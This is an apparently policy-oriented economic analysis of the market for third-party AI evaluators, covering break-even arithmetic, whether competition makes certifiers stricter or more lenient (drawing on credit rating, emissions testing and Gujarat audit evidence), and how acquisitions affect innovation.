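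Governments supply evaluation too. Britain's AI Security Institute researches the security risks of advanced AI, and it also gives money to METR.

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country, which includes evaluation as well as advice and tools for managing AI risk. Only 84 were specialists. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other main businesses and 33 companies that had built assurance for their own use of AI. Most of the specialists were small, and together they added about £360 million to the economy, an average of £4.3 million each. An earlier government study had found only 17 specialists.

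The total is a poor guide to how many firms could test a frontier model, because much of what these firms sell is advice, training and software. It is also getting old, but techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) still used the 2024 estimate of the market's value when Britain launched a consortium to build an assurance profession in June 2026. In the neighbouring field of AI security, the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that the number of providers rose from 66 in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 one. Small firms can evidently enter some parts of this business quickly.

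AI evaluators have struggled to find steady customers. Panellists at a workshop in Paris in February 2026 said that industry demand was not yet strong enough and that venture capitalists hesitated to back a market that had not shown it could grow, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Fathom campaigns for this market, which makes the admission more credible. Its paper *The Missing Layer* calls demand "episodic", and a firm can't easily hire permanent specialists for occasional work. Firms that British regulators interviewed in 2024 said most customers wanted to protect their reputations, though foreign laws were becoming a more important reason to buy. If that is right, investors are mostly waiting for legislation.

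### How many evaluators could break even

Suppose, for illustration, that the law does create steady demand, and five developers each pay $12 million a year above the direct cost of the work. Suppose also that each evaluator has fixed costs of $20 million a year, enough for a team of about 43 at AVERI's cost per head. The developers' payments above direct cost total $60 million a year, so at most three evaluators can break even.

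Even three evaluators can survive only if developers divide their work among several of them. If each developer hires just one, two evaluators get two clients each and the third gets one. The third takes in $12 million a year, $8 million less than it spends, and eventually closes, leaving two.

The table shows the largest number of evaluators that can break even, for different numbers of developers and different fixed costs. Each developer still pays $12 million. The main figure applies if developers divide their work among evaluators, and the figure in brackets applies if each developer hires only one.

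| Developers | Fixed cost of $10 million | Fixed cost of $20 million | Fixed cost of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (3) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| 5 | 6 (5) | 3 (2) | 1 (1) |
| 10 | 12 (10) | 6 (5) | 3 (2) |
| 20 | 24 (20) | 12 (10) | 6 (5) |

With five developers, a rise in fixed costs from $20 million to $40 million turns a small market into a monopoly. Longer tasks, better security and scarcer staff all raise fixed costs. With three developers and fixed costs of $40 million, no evaluator can cover its costs, and the government would have to subsidise one or do the work itself.

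Higher fees would let the market support more evaluators. If each of the five developers paid $24 million, six evaluators could break even at a fixed cost of $20 million each. Developers could probably afford this, since Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50–100 million and calls evaluation a rounding error by comparison. But a law that required deeper testing would probably raise evaluators' fixed costs along with their fees. If fixed costs rose to $40 million each, the same $24 million fees would again support only three evaluators.

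Specialisation would not necessarily help either. An evaluator that tested only for biological hazards might have fixed costs of $5 million, a quarter of the original figure. If developers also paid a quarter of the original fee, there would again be room for three evaluators. Each hazard would then have its own group of evaluators, which is closer to what Hadfield and Freedman want, but each group would be no larger than in the original market.

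Donations make a bigger difference. An evaluator whose donors cover $10 million of its $20 million fixed cost belongs in the first column of the table. Donations may be why nonprofits have been able to work on frontier models before there was much of a market. They also put start-ups at a disadvantage, because a start-up has to charge developers for work that METR has done without payment.

### The larger market for AI applications

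The figures look very different for evaluators whose clients build products on other firms' models. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) counted more than 5,800 AI companies in Britain alone, and many banks, hospitals and employers also use AI without belonging to the AI industry. If 400 such clients each paid $50,000 a year above direct costs, and an evaluator could operate with fixed costs of $1 million a year, the market would support 20 evaluators. A competition authority would then have little reason to worry if one bought another.

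Starting up is also cheaper here. An evaluator can test a finished product through the access its client already has, and may never handle an unreleased model. Running the tests can cost very little. Hugging Face lists an airline customer-service benchmark on which one pass costs between $0.31 and $180, depending on the agent.

Evaluation work varies a lot between clients. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always has to help clients define what good performance would be. One client, a carmaker, worried that an AI system would distract drivers, and no existing test covered that. Evaluators therefore gain less from being large, which leaves room for small firms, but they also struggle to grow enough to interest investors. Some uses of AI also won't need an outside evaluator. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York,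 told Fathom that hiring external auditors for every use would be unworkable, though hiring them for high-risk decisions is becoming almost standard.

A crowded market for evaluating applications could still help the frontier market a little. Evaluators could build up staff and a track record by testing applications before they approach a leading developer. They would then need secure systems, harder tests and the developer's permission, so they couldn't quickly replace a frontier evaluator that had lost its licence.

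### Whether a global market or automation would solve the problem

The world market that Hadfield and Clark propose would give evaluators of applications thousands more clients. It would add few for evaluators of frontier models, because the leading developers already sell worldwide and an evaluator in one country can work for most of them. If Chinese developers joined and raised the number of developers from five to ten, the table suggests that six evaluators could break even instead of three. But developers and their governments would have to let foreign evaluators handle some of their most valuable secrets. Mutual recognition of licences would be more useful for keeping costs down. If three countries each demanded their own secure premises and accreditation, an evaluator's fixed costs would rise, but it would gain no new developers as clients.

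Automation is the more promising reply. The AI agents that Ball is counting on can write test software, run it and read the results. Researchers have also found ways to get the same information from fewer runs. For older question-and-answer benchmarks, Hugging Face reports that evaluators could cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for tests in which the AI has to train another model. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead tries to predict how an agent's attempt will end before it finishes.

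All of these methods save computing, which isn't a sunk cost and which developers often donate. Human work on the tests costs more per task. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting more expensive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a model completes tasks near the limit of its ability for about 3% of what a person would cost. At that rate, running a model on a task with an $8,000 human baseline would cost about $240. AI could take over some of the human work. When Canal explained the price of unpublished software flaws, one AI company replied that its model could find new ones by itself. However, the evaluator would then be relying on a developer's own model to write the tests for that developer.

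Automation may also favour large evaluators. Suppose each evaluator spends $10 million a year on software to replace staff it used to hire separately for each client. The direct cost of each job falls, but each evaluator's fixed cost rises from $20 million to $30 million. If developers' total payments above direct costs stay at $60 million, the market can support two evaluators instead of three. Automation has the opposite effect if newcomers can rent the software or use a free version, because a small team could then start with much less money.

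## Whether more competition makes evaluators stricter or more lenient

Keeping a market open to several evaluators is worthwhile only if they do better work than a single one would. Supporters and critics of regulatory markets disagree about whether competing evaluators would do better. Economic models support both sides, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. Ratings of American insurers became more informative after a second agency entered the market, but vehicle testing stations in New York passed more polluting cars when they had more rivals nearby.

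### Why a monopolist might be more honest

The case for a single certifier comes from *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004), a working paper published in a journal in 2005. Strausz imagines a certifier that examines products for buyers who can't judge quality before they buy. The maker of a bad product can offer the certifier a bribe, which need not be cash. For example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, allegedly got lucrative contracts for other work. Buyers discover the truth once they use the product, and after one false certificate they never trust that certifier again.

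The certifier therefore compares the bribe with all the profit it would lose. In simplified form, it stays honest if

(price − cost) × volume × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ bribe

The price is the fee for one certificate, the cost is what the certifier spends on one examination, and the volume is the number of certificates it sells each year. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of a dollar of profit due in a year. It is less than 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the business may not last. If δ is 0.8, next year's dollar is worth 80 cents today, the following year's is worth 64 cents, and so on. The whole series adds up to δ/(1 − δ), or $4.

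Suppose ten developers each need one certificate a year, and one of them offers its certifier a bribe worth $10 million. The table shows the margin (price minus cost) that a certifier must earn on each certificate to have more to lose than to gain by taking the bribe.

| Certifiers | Clients of each | Margin needed if δ is 0.8 | Margin needed if δ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $250,000 | $1 million |
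| 2 | 5 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| 5 | 2 | $1.25 million | $5 million |

A false certificate is worth the same to the developer whoever issues it, so the bribe stays at $10 million however many certifiers there are. But when more certifiers share the market, each has less future business to lose, so it needs a higher margin on each certificate to make refusing the bribe worthwhile. Strausz concludes that competition on price tends to end in monopoly. If two certifiers each earn $500,000 per certificate, one of them can halve its margin, win all ten clients and still be trustworthy. Nobody can then undercut it, because buyers know that a certifier earning any less would take the bribe.

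To stay honest, an evaluator may even need to charge more than the fee that would maximize a monopolist's profit. As the fee rises, more makers of decent products go without a certificate, so buyers think better of uncertified products and pay more for them. The maker of a bad product then gains less from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe.

This argument implies that easy entry, by lowering fees, can remove the profits that give AI evaluators a reason to stay honest. In the first section's example, two evaluators shared ten developers and each kept $3 million a year after paying its fixed costs. At a δ of 0.8, that income is worth $12 million, enough to make a $10 million bribe unattractive. If the threat of entry forced fees down until they only just covered costs, each evaluator would have no excess profit to lose and could gain by accepting even a small bribe.

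A monopoly might not solve the problem for AI either, because the bribe could be very large. Suppose a failed evaluation would delay a model by a month and cost its developer $500 million in sales. The developer could afford to offer the evaluator up to that amount, perhaps as later contracts. At a δ of 0.8, even a sole evaluator would need an excess profit of $125 million a year to have as much to lose.

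Strausz also assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. If they discovered only one in ten, all the margins in the table would have to be ten times as large. He further assumes that buyers can punish the certifier by ignoring it, but developers could not ignore a sole evaluator whose certificate the law required, and officials would hesitate to revoke its licence, as in the first section's example. The evaluator's future profits would then be fairly safe whatever it did. Some economists therefore think competition can make reputation matter more, because it gives clients somewhere else to go.

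An American law of 2002 separated auditing from consulting to stop clients from rewarding lenient auditors with consulting work. Strausz points out that it also reduced the future income an auditor would lose if caught. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for a similar separation between evaluators and developers. Strausz's objection seems weaker for AI evaluators, because consulting work for the developer being evaluated is an obvious way to pay a bribe. But a large consulting firm could lose thousands of unrelated clients in a scandal, which may give it more reason to be honest than a start-up with three customers.

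### Why a rival might reveal more

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, reached a more favourable view of competition by studying how much certifiers choose to publish, assuming they never lie. He found that a monopolist may reveal only that a product meets some minimal standard, and that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know.

Suppose that products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and that buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless. A monopoly evaluator sells a stamp to any seller who will pay. If every seller buys one, a stamped product sells for the average value, $50, so the evaluator can charge each seller up to $50 even though buyers learn nothing from the stamp. If the evaluator instead published each product's exact value, its best fee would also be $50, but only sellers with products worth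 at least that much would pay, so it would earn half as much.

A rival certifier can win the sellers of the best products by publishing those products' exact values. Once those sellers leave, the average value of a stamped product falls, and the next-best sellers have a reason to leave too. In Lizzeri's model, this competition ends with full disclosure and certifiers charging nothing.

But in Strausz's model, a certifier that earns nothing is the least trustworthy. The two models are compatible, since one is about how much a certifier discloses and the other is about whether the disclosure is true. Competition between AI evaluators could therefore produce reports that are more detailed but less reliable. A single evaluator might give every developer a bare pass, whereas a rival could sell detailed scores to a developer with unusually good safeguards, though those scores would not necessarily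 be accurate.

### What happened when credit rating agencies gained a rival

Credit rating agencies grade companies and their debts by the risk of default. The company that receives the grade usually pays for it, much as a developer pays its evaluator. Two episodes in the United States show how existing agencies and newcomers behaved when competition increased.

The first began in the late 1980s, when S&P started rating the financial strength of insurers, a business A.M. Best had dominated for decades. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, argue that a monopolist's broad grades let a newcomer enter the market. The best insurers in each grade look no better than the worst, so they will pay for a second rating from an agency with stricter standards.

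S&P fully rated 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and more than 250 by the end of the decade. Doherty and colleagues used insurers' accounts to estimate each one's chance of failing within a year. Between 1989 and 1998, the average chance was 56% lower for S&P's clients than for A.M. Best's, yet the two agencies gave very similar grades on average. When both rated the same insurer, S&P gave the lower grade 38.3% of the time and the higher grade 4% of the time. The researchers found that S&P's standards were about 0.43 of a grade stricter, after correcting for insurers being more likely to apply when they expected a good result.

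A.M. Best also began to publish more detailed ratings. In 1992, it split its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+, and divided B+ in the same way. Insurers in the new A++ grade had an average failure risk of 0.18% a year, against 0.27% for those in A+, so the split gave buyers useful information. Doherty and colleagues think A.M. Best may have been responding to S&P, though they say the timing alone doesn't prove it.

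The second episode, Fitch's growth in the rating of American corporate bonds, went worse. Fitch had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P, but it then grew, partly by buying two other agencies in 2000. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether ratings from Moody's and S&P changed more in the industries where Fitch's share grew more.

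They found that the two older agencies became more generous. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, for example A instead of A−. With controls for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the figure was one in nine. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with an investment-grade rating where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

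Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies had less future profit to protect, as in Strausz's model. Another explanation is ratings shopping, in which a company picks the agency it expects to be most favourable. Becker and Milbourn consider this unlikely here because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the company pays. A company could add a rating from Fitch, but it couldn't avoid being rated by the other two.

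Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disagree that competition was the cause. Differences between industries that the data don't record might have both helped Fitch and raised ratings. After controlling for such differences, Bae and colleagues found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, which makes the finding of inflated ratings doubtful. The fall in predictive power is harder to dismiss, because Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. If those industries had simply become harder to judge, accounting figures should have become less useful too.

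Evidence from ratings of governments is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so the older agencies apparently don't always copy a lenient newcomer. The study suggests that tighter regulation discouraged them from inflating ratings to win business.

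The contrast between insurers and corporate bonds may arise partly because insurers went from one main agency to two, while bond issuers went from two to three. S&P also had a reason to be strict with insurers. Almost all the insurers it rated already had a rating from A.M. Best, and no regulation required a second one, so an equally generous rating from S&P would have added little.

### Vehicle emissions tests

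New York State's system for testing car emissions resembles a regulatory market. The state sets the standard and licenses private garages to do the tests, and motorists must buy a test but can choose among thousands of garages. But the state also fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied all 28 million computerised tests of ordinary petrol cars at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars fail, so on the lower estimate, each extra rival led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first few rivals made the most difference, and the effect stopped at about six.

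Stations had a good reason to please motorists. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs. Three comparisons support Bennett and colleagues' view that this fear of losing customers caused the leniency:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
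- Competition had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched stations.
- It also had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, because the rules for testing them were harder to evade.

A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several internal checks, which stay incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. The state let older cars pass with two incomplete checks but newer cars with only one, which made cheating much harder on the newer cars. For the older cars, each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points.

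Bennett and colleagues also found that new stations responded more strongly to competition than established ones. They describe the newcomers as leading a race to the bottom, but by their estimates, new stations were the more lenient group only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and only about 6% of stations had that many. With no rivals nearby, the pass rate at a station in its first year was 0.96 percentage points lower than at an established station, and each nearby rival narrowed that gap by 0.22 points.

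State supervision didn't stop competition from affecting the results. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. An AI licensing agency would have far fewer evaluators to watch, but their work would be much harder to check than an emissions test.

### Changing who chooses the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how certifiers get their work may matter more than how many there are. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which supports research on development programmes. Researchers put 233 of the plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one.

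The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under the old system routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually above it. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly cleared far fewer plants. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

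This is stronger causal evidence than the credit rating studies because plants were assigned to the new system at random. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once. Assigning auditors at random may have mattered most, or the auditors may mainly have feared the repeat measurements. A government that copied only the common pool might not get the same result. The trial also provides little evidence about whether competition would improve auditors' methods, because the auditors no longer had to win clients.

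### When competition would make AI evaluators stricter

As AI Frontiers points out, most current proposals would let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. This arrangement failed in Gujarat, and it gives evaluators the same reason to be lenient as the garages in New York. The pressure would be weaker if developers found it hard to switch, for example because they would have to reveal their secrets to a new evaluator. They would then be a bit like luxury car owners, who stay with the same garage anyway. Switching costs keep new evaluators out, as the first section explained, but they may also make it safer for an established evaluator to report bad news.

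Ratings shopping would be easier for AI developers than for companies that issue ordinary bonds. Moody's can rate a public company from its published accounts without being asked. An evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, so developers can avoid strict evaluators. Issuers of complex financial products can do the same by withholding the information an agency needs. Similar doubts have arisen about private credit, which is lending outside the banks and public bond markets. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reports concern that ratings there may be "systemically inflated", especially after the collapse of the American car lender Tricolor. However, KBRA, one of the smaller and newer agencies, had warned before the collapse that it might downgrade Tricolor, so newer agencies are not necessarily careless.

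Evaluators can test a model without permission once it is on sale. When S&P began rating insurers, it similarly used public data to rate companies that hadn't asked for a rating. Until 1994 it capped these ratings at BBB, so a strong insurer had to apply for a full rating to get a better grade. A new AI evaluator could publish tests of released models to build a reputation. That would expose some lenient verdicts by its rivals, though only after the public had begun using the models.

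Whether mistakes come to light matters as much as who pays. A bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, and few companies default, so investors take a long time to learn which rating agency was careless. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with the analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and can soon check their predictions, and research has found that competition improves the analysts' work.

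Some mistakes in AI evaluation come to light quickly, while others can stay hidden for years. If an evaluator says that a chatbot's safeguards are hard to bypass, thousands of users may prove it wrong within days. If it says that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the claim could be false for years before anything happened. Competition is therefore more likely to improve tests of everyday safeguards than tests for rare disasters, which are the ones governments care about most. Officials would have to look for mistakes in those tests themselves, as they would under the payment scheme Bova and colleagues recommend. They could repeat a sample of evaluations, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

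New evaluators will also need a commercial reason to be strict. S&P could sell stricter ratings because corporate buyers of insurance cared whether their insurer would survive. Insurers that mainly served households were less likely to buy a second rating, probably in part because state guarantee funds protected their customers. A motorist in New York gains nothing from passing a harder emissions test. AI developers would similarly gain little from a stricter evaluation wherever the law accepted any valid certificate.

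Published grades could change that. If business customers or insurers paid attention to them, a developer with good safeguards might hire a strict evaluator to prove it, perhaps in addition to the one the law required. This would work less well for catastrophic risks. Most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, so the customers have little reason to pay more for a model that makes a disaster less likely.

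Governments could also limit leniency by giving evaluators less discretion. In the emissions tests, competition stopped affecting the results when the state made the test harder to manipulate. But a fixed test would take away much of evaluators' freedom to choose their methods, which Hadfield and Clark value, and developers might learn to pass it without making their models safer. A government could still set rules for the parts that are easy to standardise, such as how many attempts a tester must make and which results it must publish, and leave evaluators free to devise the attacks.

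## Why large evaluators may buy small ones, and what that does to innovation

A large evaluator can often pay more for a small rival than the rival could earn by itself. Founders know this, so the prospect of a sale may bring new evaluators into the market, but a purchase can also end the work that made the small firm worth buying. Evidence, mostly from drugs and digital platforms, suggests that purchases of close rivals usually reduce innovation where few firms compete, as in frontier evaluation. Purchases by AI developers also threaten evaluators' independence, even if no evaluator loses a rival.

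### Why a sale can suit both sides

Suppose that a sole evaluator would earn $10 million over the life of its business, and that two rivals would earn $3 million each, less in total because they would cut fees to win each other's clients. If a newcomer enters, buying it would raise the established evaluator's expected earnings from $3 million back to $10 million, so the established firm gains at any price below $7 million. The newcomer's owners gain at any price above the $3 million they would earn by staying independent. If the two sides bargain equally well, they settle on $5 million and each is $2 million better off. Developers then pay higher fees than they would if the two firms competed.

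*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) explains why a monopolist will pay more for a patent than a newcomer would. By buying the patent, the monopolist keeps its monopoly, whereas the newcomer would gain only a share of a competitive market. In the example, an inspection company from another industry would pay at most $3 million for the small evaluator if it ran the business no better than the founders. The established evaluator would outbid that company even if it had no use for the small firm's methods.

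The buyer might then leave those methods unused. The textbook chapter by Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, shows when this is profitable. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million from its existing tests for biological hazards. A new method would bring in $12 million instead but cost $4 million to put into practice, leaving $8 million, so the evaluator shelves it. A newcomer has no existing income to give up and would use the method. Rasmusen points out that shelving an invention can save society money, and here the evaluator would spend $4 million to bring in only $2 million more. But fees measure what developers will pay, and a test that catches dangerous models more often could be worth far more to the public than to the developers who buy it.

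### Reasons other than market power

Two evaluators might also merge just to share their high fixed costs. In the earlier example, the five developers' payments exceeded direct costs by $60 million a year, and each evaluator had fixed costs of $20 million. After fixed costs, two evaluators would keep $20 million between them. If they merged and needed only one secure site, one set of tests and one security team, they would keep $40 million without raising their fees.

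A buyer may also want the small firm's staff, its unpublished tests or a licence that would take a year to get. A large inspection company with no record in frontier AI could buy an evaluator that leading developers already trust, and so get access to models it might otherwise wait years for. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), a review for the European Commission, describes similar benefits in other industries. Merged firms can combine their know-how, stop duplicating each other's research, and spread the cost of research over more sales.

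If an evaluator pays much more for a rival than the staff, tests and cost savings could be worth to it, it is probably also paying to reduce competition.

### Purchases that end a rival's work

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies across about 25 years to find out how often buyers close down the projects they buy. They counted a purchased project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same disease in the same way. They compared overlapping projects with purchased projects whose buyers had no such drug, and with projects that nobody bought.

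After the sale, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than other purchased projects to show signs of development in a given year. Before the sale, the two groups had developed at similar rates. Most of the gap came from projects that buyers dropped at once. Where few existing drugs competed, development of overlapping projects fell by about 36% relative to other purchased projects, but there was no clear fall in more crowded markets. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the purchases they studied, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions, which buyers made to stop a future competitor.

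The study was observational, since buyers choose their targets, but the researchers checked several innocent explanations. Buyers might have kept a firm's best projects and dropped the rest, but the effect was even larger when the firm had only one project. They might have wanted the scientists instead, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the size at which American companies must notify the competition authorities, which suggests that some buyers wanted to avoid scrutiny.

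An evaluator would probably find it harder than a drug company to suppress a rival's method. Patents stop other companies from making the same drug, but many evaluators publish their methods, and staff who leave after a sale can build similar tests elsewhere. If evaluators kept as few of the acquired firm's staff as the drug companies did, a buyer might be left with only a name and some software. The buyer could still do lasting damage by closing a firm that had won developers' trust, because a successor would have to earn that trust itself.

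A purchase can also slow innovation even if the buyer closes no projects. Suppose a better test would win an evaluator two clients from a rival, each worth $12 million a year above direct costs. If the evaluator buys the rival, it gets those clients anyway, so the better test brings in extra money only if it cuts costs or justifies a higher fee. But the merged firm can also apply any cost saving to more clients. Haucap and Stiebale therefore conclude that theory alone can't settle whether mergers help or harm innovation.

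### How the hope of a sale affects entry

The profits that tempt a large evaluator to buy a small one can also encourage founders to start new companies, as the earlier example of a $4 million test showed. This is the main idea of *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988). A newcomer can pressure the established firm to make an offer by threatening to keep prices low until it does. The established firm may even weaken its own position by building spare capacity to deter newcomers, because that capacity would make a price war more severe and the firm more eager to end it by buying the newcomer.

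Rasmusen also found two things that discourage this kind of entry. The first is a supply of further newcomers. If the established evaluator buys one rival for $5 million and another appears the next year, its earnings fall again and it has wasted the money. It may therefore refuse to buy anyone, and a founder who expects that will stay out. The second is the presence of several established firms. Suppose three evaluators earn $1.5 million each, and one buys another. The buyer's earnings rise to $3 million, but the gain is no more than the target was already earning. The third evaluator's earnings also double, and it pays nothing, so each firm would rather another made the purchase.

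Some venture capitalists think that buy-outs by the largest technology companies discourage start-ups. They use the term "kill zone" for types of product that investors avoid because a giant would quickly buy any newcomer. In *Kill Zone*, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales explain how buy-outs could discourage start-ups even though a sale should reward the founder. The sale price depends on how many customers the newcomer could win if it stayed independent. But customers who expect a giant to absorb a newcomer's app have little reason to learn to use it now. The app attracts fewer users, so the giant can buy it cheaply, and investors earn too little to justify funding the next one.

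Something similar could happen among evaluators. A developer that expects its present evaluator to buy a new one soon may wait for the purchase rather than show its secrets to strangers. Suppose this leaves the new evaluator with expected earnings of $1 million and the established one with $7 million. Buying the newcomer would then add only $3 million to the established firm's earnings, so the price would be between $1 million and $3 million. A founder who had to spend $4 million to start up would stay out, though the earlier price of $5 million would have covered that cost.

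Three researchers at the Chicago Booth business school examined nine purchases by Google or Facebook. According to the school, venture investment in similar products fell by more than 40% on average over the next three years, whereas it rose by more than 40% after purchases by other companies. Nine purchases is a very small sample, but *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups*, which covers 742 product markets from 2003 to 2021, also finds that buy-outs by technology giants reduced entry and venture funding.

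The effect should be weaker among evaluators. A new evaluator can attract customers by charging less, which a new app often can't do because many apps are already free. Social networks and app stores also become more useful as more people join them, but evaluators do so only slightly. Still, investors' reaction may depend on who the buyer is. They might welcome news that an inspection company had bought a small evaluator, because it would suggest that others could sell too. They might react differently if one dominant evaluator bought every promising newcomer.

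### Hollenbeck's model

Firms that enter a market hoping to be bought may make up for the competition lost when they sell. Bova and colleagues say that whether they do depends on context, and cite the 2020 published version of *Horizontal Mergers and Innovation in Concentrated Industries*. The 2018 version (Hollenbeck, 2018) contains the most detailed model of this question.

In each period of the model, firms can invest in better products or leave the market, and one new firm may enter. Firms take turns, in random order, offering to buy a competitor, until one deal goes through or all have had a chance. The remaining firms then compete for customers on price and quality. In the main version, a buyer closes the product it has bought, so every purchase harms customers at first. Hollenbeck simulated 500,000 periods with buy-outs and 500,000 without.

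When firms could buy each other, a newcomer entered in 27.2% of periods, compared with 10.7% when they could not. Leading firms rarely bought a newcomer with a very poor product, so newcomers had a reason to improve before they sold. The best product on the market improved more than twice as fast, and customers were better off on average, even though the share of periods with only one firm rose from 14% to 34%.

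The table shows how the results depend on two of the assumptions. The innovation rate is the average number of steps by which the best product improves per period, and customers' benefit is in arbitrary units.

| Version of the model | Innovation rate without buy-outs | Innovation rate with buy-outs | Customers' benefit without buy-outs | Customers' benefit with buy-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.35 | 0.82 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
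| Firms can improve a product by only one step per period | 0 | 0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Customers agree more about which product is best | 0.51 | 0.89 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Customers agree much less about which product is best | 0.12 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The last two rows concern horizontal differentiation, the extent to which customers prefer different products for reasons other than overall quality. When differentiation is low, a better product wins many customers, so removing a rival is worth a lot. The typical buy-out price was 2.4 times as high when differentiation was lowest as when it was highest, so founders could hope for much more from a sale.

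When entry was expensive, new firms entered only to replace those that had been bought, there was very little innovation, and customers did better without buy-outs. Customers also did better without buy-outs if new firms could start only with a product of the lowest quality.

### Whether AI evaluation meets the conditions

Entry costs are probably too high in frontier evaluation to meet Hollenbeck's condition, but they may well be low enough in the evaluation of AI applications. For frontier evaluators, Hollenbeck's results therefore support Bova and colleagues' suspicion that barriers to entry will matter more than the hope of being bought.

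AI evaluation comes closer to meeting Hollenbeck's condition on the speed of innovation. The methods are young, and a small team might need only a few weeks to find a way past an AI model's safeguards that larger evaluators had missed. But in Hollenbeck's model, newcomers must also be able to start with a reasonably good product. A safety team that left a leading developer, as Clark and Hadfield imagined, might manage this. Most other newcomers can't test unreleased AI models until they have a reputation, which puts them closer to the version of Hollenbeck's model in which buy-outs did harm.

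Horizontal differentiation is harder to judge. It could be low within each kind of frontier hazard, because developers that need the same test, for biological hazards for example, may largely agree about who does it best. It seems high among evaluators of applications, whose clients range from carmakers to hospitals and want different things tested. If so, neither market clearly meets all the conditions. Frontier evaluation is expensive to enter, and the applications market, though cheap to enter, is too differentiated.

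Firms in Hollenbeck's model get better at whatever their customers value. This is another problem for AI evaluation because the customers are developers, while the main beneficiaries of good evaluation are other people. If developers all preferred the quickest and least demanding evaluator, low differentiation would make things worse, because founders hoping to be bought would compete on speed and leniency. In the model, this would count as innovation. The prospect of a buy-out helps the public only if the licensing agency can ensure that evaluators win clients by being accurate.

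An agency that licenses evaluators might not be satisfied with a faster average rate of innovation, because it needs a second evaluator to take over if it revokes a licence. In Hollenbeck's model, the market had only one firm about a third of the time. After a purchase, customers' benefit fell by about half and took six to eight periods to recover. Firms in the model value the next period's profit at 92.5% of today's, which suggests that a period is roughly a year. Developers release new AI models far more often than once a year.

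Hollenbeck still sees a role for governments in protecting competition. In an interview for UCLA Anderson Review's *In Some Industries, Are Corporate Combinations Actually Good for Consumers?*, he said it was probably more important to stop firms from locking customers into long contracts or making it hard for them to switch. Kamepalli and his colleagues would also rather make switching easier than ban buy-outs. In AI evaluation, though, easier switching would also help developers leave strict evaluators.

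### What happened after real mergers

Haucap and Stiebale report that the great majority of studies of real mergers between competitors find large falls in innovation, a less encouraging result than Hollenbeck's model gives. After the European drug mergers that Haucap and colleagues studied, patenting fell by more than 40% within four years at the merging firms and by more than 25% at their competitors. In the United States, companies no longer had to report hundreds of smaller mergers after a rule change in 2000, and one study found that these unreported deals reduced patenting by 30%.

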